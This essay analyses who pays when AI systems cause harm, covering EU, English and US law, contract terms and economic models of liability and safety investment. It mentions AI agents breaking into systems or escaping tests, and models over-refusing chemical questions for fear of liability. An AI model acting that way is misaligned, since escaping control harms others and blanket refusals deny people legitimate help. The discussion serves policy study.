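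It is uncertain whether any of this covers bad advice. The directive's introduction states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held under the old directive that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

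A developer could say the same about a chatbot's answer on bleach. The customer could reply that a newspaper only carries a writer's advice, while a chatbot's function is to produce answers, and one that invents dangerous answers is working badly. Her argument seems better, because the EU chose to include AI systems in its product liability rules and people are entitled to expect that a shop's chatbot won't endanger them. But courts will have to decide when a harmful answer is a software defect and when it is only information.

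Even a broad reading would leave many victims without a claim. The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, and companies cannot claim under it. It would therefore exclude Moffatt's fare, the harm to the Munich publishers' reputation and Mobley's job applications.

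### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who needed to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. This would have helped with harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

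The dispute resumed after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

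The AI Act sets safety duties but has no rule on who must compensate an injured person. The Munich judges noted this when they decided the Google case under ordinary German law. The Act lets people complain to a regulator, in addition to any remedies they have under national law.

Still, the Munich case shows that Europe has liability rules even without the withdrawn directive. But claimants who have to prove fault lack consistent help with evidence. The gap van Sparrentak identified is also real. The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it to recover its losses from OpenAI's tests.

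The disagreement does not exactly follow party or commercial lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, says that Axel Voss, a centre-right member, is among those who see gaps in the law. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

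### Duties and contribution in English law

England has no special statute on AI liability, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered how existing law would apply to unintended harms. Its July 2026 statement is not binding, but judges have adopted some of its earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

If there is no contract between the victim and the company, the usual claim is for negligence. In the Taskforce's view, as summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and the makers of tools for a specific task may often owe a duty of care. The Taskforce considers developers of general-purpose models less exposed to liability if someone else applies the model in an unforeseeable way or without adequate testing.

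Even so, the shop's careless choice would not automatically clear the developer. Retailers often use chatbots to answer customers, who often ask about cleaning products, so this use was foreseeable. The developer could make a stronger argument if a factory had used the model to control its chemical tanks without testing it.

Strict liability is much narrower in England than it will be in the EU. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, and that the Taskforce does not think most chatbots are goods. A customer injured by a chatbot in Dublin might need to prove only a defect, while one injured by the same chatbot in London would probably have to prove negligence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the English rules.

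A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that a National Health Service trust that has to pay for harm done by a faulty AI diagnostic tool could seek a contribution from the tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

Suppose the trust pays a patient £100,000 for an injury that was entirely the developer's fault. Under the Act, a court can order the developer to reimburse the whole amount, but only if the developer is also liable to the patient for the same damage. If the developer owed the patient no duty of care, perhaps because it supplied a general-purpose model for a different purpose, the trust would recover nothing under the Act. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) therefore stresses the importance of indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover another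 party's losses.

For defamation, the Taskforce asks whether a company participated in publishing a false statement or authorised it. Mishcon de Reya explains that a company is more likely to meet this test if it reviews an AI's output before publication, or deliberately uses AI to publish statements as part of its business. Without the second condition, a company might avoid responsibility by never checking what its AI wrote.

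### American bills and state laws

Two bills in the US Senate would move liability in opposite directions. In September 2025, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which went to the Judiciary Committee. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about safety, or unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could face the same liability as a developer.

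Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI for clients, as long as the developers publish specified information about their systems. The professionals would remain responsible for using the systems carefully.

The RISE Act relies on an intermediary who can understand the information and act on it. It is more reasonable to expect this of a radiologist than of a shop assistant selling bleach. But even a radiologist cannot correct a fault in the model, and may not be able to detect it from the developer's documents.

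Some states have stopped defendants from blaming the AI itself. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Under a narrower 2024 Utah law, a business that breaks certain consumer protection laws cannot excuse itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or performed the unlawful act.

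These laws do not determine which human party should pay. In California, the shop could not argue that the assistant alone was to blame, but it could still argue that the developer was more at fault, that the injury was unforeseeable, or that the assistant's answer did not cause it.

### What contracts do

SCL reports that the Taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way for businesses in an AI supply chain to divide their risks. A contract might limit how much the developer owes the shop if the model fails, or require one company to indemnify the other against claims.

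Suppose the shop has agreed to indemnify the developer against any claim arising from the assistant. Under the jury's percentages from the previous section, the developer's share of the neighbour's $10,000 loss is $2,000 and the shop's is $6,000. The developer pays the neighbour its share and recovers it from the shop, which ends up bearing $8,000. If the shop goes bankrupt before reimbursing the developer, the developer bears the $2,000 itself.

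The neighbour's rights are the same in either case, because he never agreed to the contract. The same is true of people injured by a chatbot's user. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in a California state court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's case merely because of the other one. OpenAI might be able to use its terms against the estate of Soelberg, who used ChatGPT, but he could not give away his mother's rights by accepting them.

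Similarly, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that seven families of shooting victims allege OpenAI decided not to warn the police about the shooter's violent conversations. Whatever the merits of those claims, the shooter could not have agreed on the victims' behalf that OpenAI would owe them nothing.

Providers usually write terms that favour themselves. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared how 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools dealt with ownership, liability and data. The providers commonly gave users rights to the output but made them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful.

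Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to what the user had paid or $100, whichever was greater. Replit and Cursor required users to cover certain losses they caused the provider. OpenAI offered some business customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims about output, but not if they had "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". That indemnity does not cover poisoning, but a similar condition in one that covered injuries would exclude the shop that switched off its filter.

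Such a condition can be fair, because a developer that provides a working filter has good reason not to insure a customer who removes it. A $100 limit is harder to defend if the provider's own carelessness puts someone in hospital. Treude studied programming tools, whose users can often test the output. The same terms seem less reasonable for a shopper who asks a chatbot about chemicals.

Courts and legislators also limit how far a contract can reduce a business's liability. In the UK, a business cannot use contract terms to escape liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company cannot exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. American law varies by state, but courts are often suspicious of terms that excuse a business from liability for physically injuring a consumer.

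### Whether warnings and disclaimers transfer responsibility

Warnings and disclaimers can look alike, but a warning such as "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" explains how to avoid an injury, while a disclaimer such as "We are not responsible for errors" states only what the company hopes a court will decide. The common notice that AI can make mistakes is somewhere in between, because it gives customers a reason to be careful but does not identify which answer is wrong.

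The argument that a warning transfers responsibility is strongest when the user knows about the particular danger and has a safe alternative. Mishcon de Reya describes the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route although he knows it is hazardous and another route would avoid the danger. A court would probably reduce his compensation. The same would apply to the customer if she had read a clear warning on the bottles.

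A general notice helps much less. Suppose an assistant gives 99 correct answers out of 100 and shows the same notice under every answer. The customer learns that she can usually ignore the notice, and nothing distinguishes the one answer that could hurt her. She could check every answer, but the assistant would then lose much of its value, as the Munich judges said of Google's summaries.

An American case shows that warning users about a model's limitations can sometimes protect its developer from liability. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a legal complaint, its output falsely described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The judge thought a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had displayed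 warnings about its limitations. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI.

The journalist did not believe the answer and quickly found that it was false. The warnings helped because defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, and this reader was not misled. The Munich judges found nothing in Google's summary to suggest that it was unreliable. The two decisions therefore conflict less than their results suggest, and neither supports the idea that a notice always shifts the blame to the reader.

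A specific warning from one business to another is more likely to transfer some responsibility, because the recipient can act on it. If the developer tells the shop that the model often gives dangerous advice about chemicals and that the shop must leave the filter on, the shop is much more to blame if it switches the filter off. The developer may still be at fault if it could easily have corrected the model, since under American product law, a warning is generally not a substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available.

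A company's other statements also affect how seriously anyone should take its warning. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states have yet to prove this. But if a company advertises its chatbot as trustworthy and mentions the dangers only in terms of use that few people read, it has a weak argument that its users knowingly accepted the risk.

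## Which liability rule makes each party take care

Courts mostly ask who ought to pay for an injury that has already happened, while economists who study liability ask how developers, shops and users will behave if they know in advance who will have to pay. These economists usually want the total cost of accidents and precautions to be as low as possible. That means accepting some accidents, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

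### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider.

The table uses the earlier figures for 1,000 shops, where the developer can correct the model for $200,000 a year and each shop can run a filter for $300. The last column shows the results if the correction costs $100,000 and each filter costs $50.

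| Precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost at original prices | Total cost at lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Correction only | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Filters only | $200,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Both | $20,000 | $520,000 | $170,000 |

At the original prices, the developer is the least-cost avoider. Once the developer has corrected the model, the filters would cost $300,000 and prevent only $80,000 of harm. At the lower prices, the developer and the shops should both act. Calabresi's idea is less helpful in that case, because charging the whole loss to the developer would give the shops no reason to spend $50 on a filter.

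The cheapest avoider also depends on the type of harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research group LawAI, considers a patient who relies on false medical information from an AI. The developer, the deployer, the platform that spread the information and the patient could each have taken precautions, and reasonable people will disagree about which precaution was cheapest. The paper suggests looking first to developers and deployers when a failure is unpredictable, and to users when misuse is deliberate.

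A discussion of *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives a reason for this distinction. A maker can often guard against users' mistakes with a single design change, so that users don't all have to be constantly careful. Malice is harder to guard against because a malicious user can look for a way around each safeguard, though he could avoid the harm without any effort by not attempting it.

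Sometimes the deployer is better placed than the developer to prevent harm. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a stockbroker using a general-purpose model is more likely than the model's developer to be the least-cost avoider of a breach of securities law. A broker already has to know those rules, whereas a shop that sells bleach has no similar expertise in how language models fail.

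### How shares weaken incentives

Dividing a loss among parties who should all take care can leave one of them with too little reason to do so. Suppose a developer can prevent an expected harm of $100,000 by spending $30,000, but knows that it will bear only 20% of any loss. Spending the $30,000 would save it only $20,000, so it does nothing, and society misses a net saving of $70,000. The precaution would save the developer money only if its share were more than 30%.

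Raising the developer's share lowers somebody else's. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that this problem has no solution if the shares have to add up to the total. He considered workers who produce something together and divide all the proceeds, when nobody can see how hard each one worked. Border (2004) sets out the proof in lecture notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*. The main idea has four steps:

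1. A worker has the full incentive to make an effort only if he loses a dollar whenever his slacking costs the team a dollar.
2. Nobody can tell who slacked, so every worker's pay has to fall by a dollar.
3. In a team of three, total pay therefore has to fall by $3.
4. The team has only $1 less to divide, so this is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to harm. If sᵢ is the share of each extra dollar of harm that party i pays, all the parties have the full incentive to take care only if sᵢ = 1 for each of them, but the shares of a single loss must add up to 1. The developer, the modifier and the shop can't each bear the neighbour's whole $10,000 loss if they pay only $10,000 between them.

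One solution is to let the total payments exceed the victim's loss. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes a rule, proposed by Miceli and Segerson, under which each polluter pays for all the extra damage its own waste causes. When each load of waste does more damage than the last, the payments add up to more than the victim lost. The rule gives polluters the right incentives, but courts do not usually let victims collect more than their losses, so someone else would have to receive the surplus.

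### Paying only for a skipped precaution

Holmström's problem arises because nobody can see what each worker did. A court can often find out whether a shop ran its filter, so it can make each party's payment depend on that party's own conduct. Under a negligence rule, a party that took the required care pays nothing, and if only one party was careless, it pays for the whole loss.

The lower prices in the table show why this works. Suppose the law requires both the correction and the filters, and the shops count as one party. If the shops run their filters and the developer does nothing, only the developer is careless, so it must pay for all $200,000 of the remaining harm. It would rather spend $100,000 on the correction. If the developer corrects the model and the shops do nothing, the shops owe $100,000 and would rather spend $50,000 on filters.

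They also have no reason to both be careless. If they were, they would owe $1 million between them, while the precautions cost only $150,000. However a court divided the $1 million, at least one party would owe more than its precautions cost, so it would take care. The other would then be the only careless party, and would take care too.

John Brown built the first formal economic model of liability in 1973, according to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, studied several parties who injure someone else. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, sets out a proof that two such parties will both take the required care if the court sets it at the level that minimises total costs, however the court would have divided a loss between them. The percentage assigned to each party therefore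 matters only when this reasoning fails.

Kornhauser and Revesz consider a version of several liability in which a careless polluter pays only in proportion to its waste, even if the other polluter was careful and owes nothing. The careless polluter then takes too little care because it doesn't pay for all the harm it caused. Comparative fault avoids this problem if the jury assigns percentages only to parties that were at fault.

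Under negligence, the court also needs a great deal of information. It has to observe the harm, work out the best level of care and observe the care that each party took (Shavell, 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). In this case, the court would have to know what the correction costs, how many dangerous answers it prevents and whether the developer made it.

If companies cannot predict what a court will require, they may take too much care. A developer might make its model refuse every question about chemicals, including questions from people who need to know which products to keep apart.

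Golding found that how courts divide a loss matters when companies know more than the courts do. A rule that lets a court adjust each party's share can then give better incentives than one that leaves the whole loss on whichever party the victim sues. Developers know more about their models than judges do, so even a jury's rough percentages of fault may improve incentives.

### Strict liability and negligence compared

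Under strict liability, a court needs to know only that the party caused the harm and how large it was. A company that bears the entire loss has reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including ones that no judge would think of. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that courts struggle to include in a negligence standard. A developer could perhaps invent a better way to find false safety claims in training data, but a court would be unlikely to find it negligent for failing to do so.

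Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity takes place. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell showed that a careful company under a negligence rule ignores the harm that its care does not prevent. With both precautions in the table, each shop's assistant still causes an expected $20 of harm a year. If one more shop would gain $10 a year from an assistant, after its other costs, society would be better off if the shop did not install one. The shop would still install it under negligence, because it would not have to pay for the accidents, but not under strict liability, because it would have to pay the expected $20.

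In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that strict liability should apply to developing the most advanced AI. He compares such development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* favours negligence, partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. For example, a free model might save a hospital thousands of hours of work but earn the developer nothing. If the developer had to pay for all the harm the model caused but received little of its benefit, it might not release a model that benefits society overall. This is a serious objection to strict liability for general-purpose models, though it supports subsidising useful models as much as it supports making their victims bear the losses.

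The rules also differ in the cost of proof. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive. Strict liability probably leads to more claims, but each should be cheaper because nobody has to argue over whether the company was careful. It is unclear which rule costs less overall.

For an injured person, the difficulty of proving that an AI company was careless may matter more than the average cost. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to make this easier. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful. The rule would bring negligence closer to strict liability in the cases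 where outsiders know least about what the developer did.

Both strict liability and negligence can hold victims responsible for their own carelessness. If the developer always paid in full, the customer would have no financial reason to read the labels, though she would still want to avoid injury. Shavell notes that courts can deal with this under strict liability by denying compensation to careless victims. He also finds that comparative fault can lead both sides to take proper care under a negligence rule, so courts don't need to return to the old all-or-nothing rule to create good incentives.

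The case for strict liability is strong when there is only one company to deter, but with several it brings back Holmström's problem, because they have to divide the damages even if all of them were careful. A negligence rule avoids that problem but depends on what the court can observe about each company's care.

### Parties who cannot pay

Both rules work only if a party expects to have to pay. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Such a party takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. The term can also cover people whom a court cannot reach, such as an anonymous user who asks for a toxic gas recipe, or someone in another country who poisons training data.

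A large developer can be judgment-proof too. If a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. It would not spend $200 million to eliminate the risk, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost.

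A bankrupt shop also weakens the developer's incentives. In the example with a $30,000 precaution, suppose the shop has no money and stays careless because it has nothing to lose. Under several liability, a careless developer can expect to pay 20% of the $100,000, or $20,000, so it skips the precaution. Under joint and several liability, it would owe the neighbour the full amount, so it takes the precaution. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes this as making one wrongdoer the insurer of another.

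Making a company responsible for an insolvent partner's share doesn't always lead to more care. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect in which the added share makes the company's bill so large that it behaves as if it were insolvent itself. A small developer that would go bankrupt whether it was slightly or very careless has little reason to be only slightly careless. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither joint and several liability nor several liability is always better when some parties may be unable to pay their share.

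Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied who should pay when someone using a product hurts an outsider. If users can pay in full and can see how safe the product is, holding only them liable is enough. They will take care, and they will pay extra for a safer product because it reduces the damages they expect to pay. If users cannot pay in full, Hay and Spier recommend that the user pay as much as he can and the manufacturer pay the rest.

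Suppose an accident costs $50,000 and the shop has only $15,000. Under this rule, the developer pays the other $35,000. The shop still takes too little care, since it can lose only $15,000. But the developer now has a reason to make its model safer, and its price will include the cost of the harm that the shop can't pay for.

This rule can backfire when some users are much more dangerous than others. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99. The remaining buyer values it at $310.01 but causes $300 of harm and cannot pay for it. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, it must charge everyone $13 to cover the average of $3 per buyer. The harmless buyers then drop out, and the price rises to $310, which only the dangerous buyer will pay. Selling to all 100 buyers would have produced a net benefit of about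 $296 after subtracting the harm, while selling only to the dangerous buyer produces a net benefit of one cent.

The example depends on the manufacturer being unable to tell its customers apart. But a developer that runs its model on its own computers can charge a shop more for switching off the filter, or refuse to serve it. A developer that lets anyone download its model can do neither, so making it pay for every user's harm could drive away many harmless users.

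Hay and Spier also ask how far up the chain liability should go. Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people, and Hay and Spier leave open whether the suppliers of all three should have been liable. For AI, a similar chain could run from the user to the developer and on to the company that made its chips. The idea of covering the shortfall doesn't set a stopping point, but its purpose suggests one. Charging a company for someone else's harm improves safety only if the company can do something about that harm. A developer can, but a person whose forum post ended up in the training data hardly ever can.

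Another response is to make risky companies buy insurance. If an insurer can see how careful developers are, it can charge careless ones more, which gives them a reason to improve. If it can't, insurance protects victims but weakens developers' incentive to take care. Hay and Spier add that compulsory insurance for users alone gives manufacturers too little reason to make safer products. Insurers also could not pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

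### Punitive damages for near misses

The law can already multiply damages when wrongdoers usually escape liability. If victims trace only one in four injuries to the company responsible, Shavell's formula multiplies the damages by four. The company would then pay $40,000 for a $10,000 injury when it was caught, so its expected payment per injury would be the full $10,000.

Weil would apply a similar idea to catastrophes. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate the victims. A developer has little reason to fear a lawsuit after such a disaster, so Weil wants it to pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the risk it was taking. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.

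Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and does $2 million of damage, and the same failure had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $10 million, so the developer would pay $2 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary, identifies two obstacles in current American law: claimants usually have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are available only in limited circumstances. His fuller plan, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, would combine punitive damages with strict liability and require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain more dangerous abilities.

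One objection is that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making catastrophes less likely. They would then avoid the punitive damages, and everyone else would lose the warnings that small accidents provide. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of reducing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. An escaped agent could qualify, because better isolation of test systems might reduce both. The customer's injury would not qualify, because teaching a model that two cleaning products are dangerous together wouldn't help prevent a global disaster.

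How a court would arrive at the 1-in-100,000 figure is less clear. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the right punitive payment would be $1 million instead of $10 million, and a single accident is little evidence of which is correct. The plan also does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first. But these problems do not make zero the best estimate, and a court that awards only ordinary damages effectively prices the catastrophic risk at zero.

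Ramakrishnan worries that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. Claimants can use a developer's own findings as evidence against it. Larger damages could make this worse. A duty to test would only partly help, because it is hard to prove that a company avoided looking for a danger nobody else knew about.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) would instead give liability the main role. For risks larger than any company's assets, the case for regulation seems stronger, since an inspector can require a precaution before anything goes wrong, whether or not the developer could pay for the harm.

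### Whether bargaining makes the rule irrelevant

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people can often bargain to adopt the cheapest precaution, whoever the law holds liable. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates this with steam trains whose sparks set fire to crops. If the cheapest solution is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, a liable railway can pay him to plant it.

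At the original prices in the table, the developer is the least-cost avoider. Suppose the law holds only the shops liable. Each shop would spend $300 on a filter and still face $200 in expected accident costs, for a total of $500. With a corrected model and no filter, it would face only $100 in expected accident costs. Each shop would therefore pay up to $400 more for a corrected model, and the correction costs the developer $200 per shop. They should be able to agree on a price, and the developer would then correct the model even though it isn't liable.

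But the neighbour has no part in this bargain. The developer and the shop will negotiate only over losses that one of them expects to bear. If neither owes him anything, or if the shop would go bankrupt, they save money by choosing a cheaper and more dangerous model. He could in theory pay them to be careful, but he doesn't know the assistant exists until the gas reaches him.

The bargain also fails if the shop can't check whether the developer has made the correction. The developer could charge for it, skip it and keep the $200,000. A sensible shop would suspect this and refuse to pay extra. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) reach a similar result in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In their economic model, holding the deployer liable works well if the deployer can see how accurate the AI is, but otherwise a developer free of liability invests nothing in accuracy.

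The developer could solve this by promising to pay any claims itself, since it would then lose money by skipping the correction. Such promises exist, but AI companies more often write terms that make the customer responsible. The initial legal rule on who is liable therefore matters a good deal, especially for people outside the contract.

### The fair share and the useful share

The jury in the earlier example may have been right to find the developer only 20% at fault. But if the developer expects its customers to be careless and its own share to stay at 20%, it may not pay to correct the model. A fixed share would give it the full incentive only if that share were 100%, and then the shop would owe nothing.

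The conflict is smaller under a negligence rule with joint and several liability, at least for the neighbour's claim. A careful developer pays nothing, and a careless one must pay whatever the shop cannot. This also seems fair to the neighbour.

Even if the developer and the shop both take every required precaution, a few dangerous answers will still get through, and nobody will owe the neighbour anything. At the lower prices in the table, victims would bear $20,000 of harm a year. Shavell argues that insurance can compensate people much more cheaply than lawsuits, so the main reason to have liability is to prevent accidents. The neighbour could reasonably reply that he should not have to buy insurance against a chatbot he did not choose to use.

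## What each allocation does to upstream alignment work

A developer may leave safety work to its customers if it expects them to bear the cost of accidents. If the law made a shop alone responsible for its AI assistant's answers, the developer could skip correcting its model and let the shop pay for filters and lawyers. But the shop might instead insist on a safer model and pay more for it, and the same law would then lead the developer to do more safety work. Economists' models of AI supply chains have produced both results.

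### When rules for downstream firms reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use. The developer brings the product to a safety level β₀, and the downstream firm can then raise it to β₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms divide in proportions they agree on beforehand. Their profits are

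developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how much safety work costs. Because of the squares, doubling the amount of safety work quadruples its cost.

Suppose the firms split the revenue equally and the other constants are all 1. Each extra unit of safety then earns the downstream firm 0.5, so the firm adds safety until another unit would cost more than that, which happens at 0.25. The developer faces the same calculation and also invests 0.25. The final safety level is 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

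Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. This minimum is below the level the firms reached without it, but it lets the developer invest nothing and rely on the downstream firm to obey the law. The downstream firm then has to do all the safety work, at a cost of 0.49² = 0.2401. Its revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with a tiny profit. The developer also receives 0.245 but has no costs, so it does better than before, while safety falls to 0.49.

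A lower floor can do more damage. In the same equations, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes it profitable for the developer to stop investing, and safety drops to the floor. A floor of 0.40 would reduce safety by a fifth. A floor of 0.60 would raise safety to 0.60, but the developer would contribute only about 0.05 of that, just enough to keep the downstream firm from giving up.

The result is better if the regulator also sets a minimum for the developer. The last row of the table shows what happens if the developer has to reach 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1.

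| Rule | Developer invests | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floors for both firms | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both firms earn more with the two floors than with none, but a promise alone would not have secured this result. Once the developer had invested 0.50, the downstream firm would earn more by adding only 0.25, and the developer's profit would drop to 0.125. The floors prevent the downstream firm from breaking its promise in this way. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

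They prove that some weak safety floor imposed only on the downstream firm will reduce safety however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets part of it. Safety tends to fall more when the developer's share is large.

Only some of these results about regulation carry over to liability. A negligence rule works much like a regulatory minimum, because a shop that takes the required care owes no damages. If courts expected only modest care from shops and none from developers, a developer could likewise leave the work to the shops.

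Under strict liability, by contrast, a firm has to pay for harm however careful it was. Suppose the downstream firm has to pay 0.2 times the amount by which final safety falls short of 1. In the same equations, it would add 0.35 instead of 0.25. The developer would still invest 0.25, so safety would rise to 0.60. If the developer had to pay instead, it would invest 0.35, the downstream firm would add 0.25, and safety would again be 0.60. With a single downstream firm, safety is the same whichever of them pays. But if a thousand shops used the model, the developer's extra work would protect the customers of all of them.

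### When customers will pay for a safer model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches the opposite conclusion about floors. In his economic model, one developer serves several competing firms, which lose money when the AI causes an accident. The developer and the firms can all reduce accidents by collecting safety training data. A floor on the downstream firms never lowers the developer's investment and sometimes raises it.

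For example, suppose a new rule requires each of ten shops to use an assistant that has been trained on the equivalent of 1,000 safety examples, and each example would cost a shop $10. If the developer has already trained its model on 400 of them, each shop saves $4,000. If the developer and the shop split that saving equally, the developer can charge each shop an extra $2,000, or $20,000 in total, so it would still profit if training on the 400 examples cost it $15,000. Without the rule, the shops might have wanted less safety training and paid less for it.

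Two assumptions account for most of the disagreement. The first is when the firms bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the firms divide the revenue before the developer does any safety work, so the developer cannot use a safer model to justify a larger share. In Tsoy's, they negotiate the fee afterwards, when the developer can charge for the work it has saved the other firms.

The models also differ in what downstream firms would do without a rule. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the downstream firm adds 0.25 however little the developer has done, so a developer that cuts back gets a less safe product. The floor removes this deterrent. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms already make up for whatever the developer leaves undone, until they reach the safety level that suits them. A floor below that level changes nothing, and a higher one makes the developer's work more valuable to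 them. Tsoy himself attributes the difference in results to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly.

Which assumptions fit better probably depends on the customer. A bank that tests several AI models before signing a contract can reward a developer for good safety work. A small shop that accepts a standard price and cannot test the model is more like Laufer and colleagues' downstream firm.

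Even Tsoy's developer may do too little safety work. In the example above, the 400 examples saved the shops $40,000 but earned the developer only $20,000. If the examples had cost $30,000, the developer would not have bought them, although the group would have gained overall. The shops could offer to share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the developer's safety work and recover some of the money by taxing the firms.

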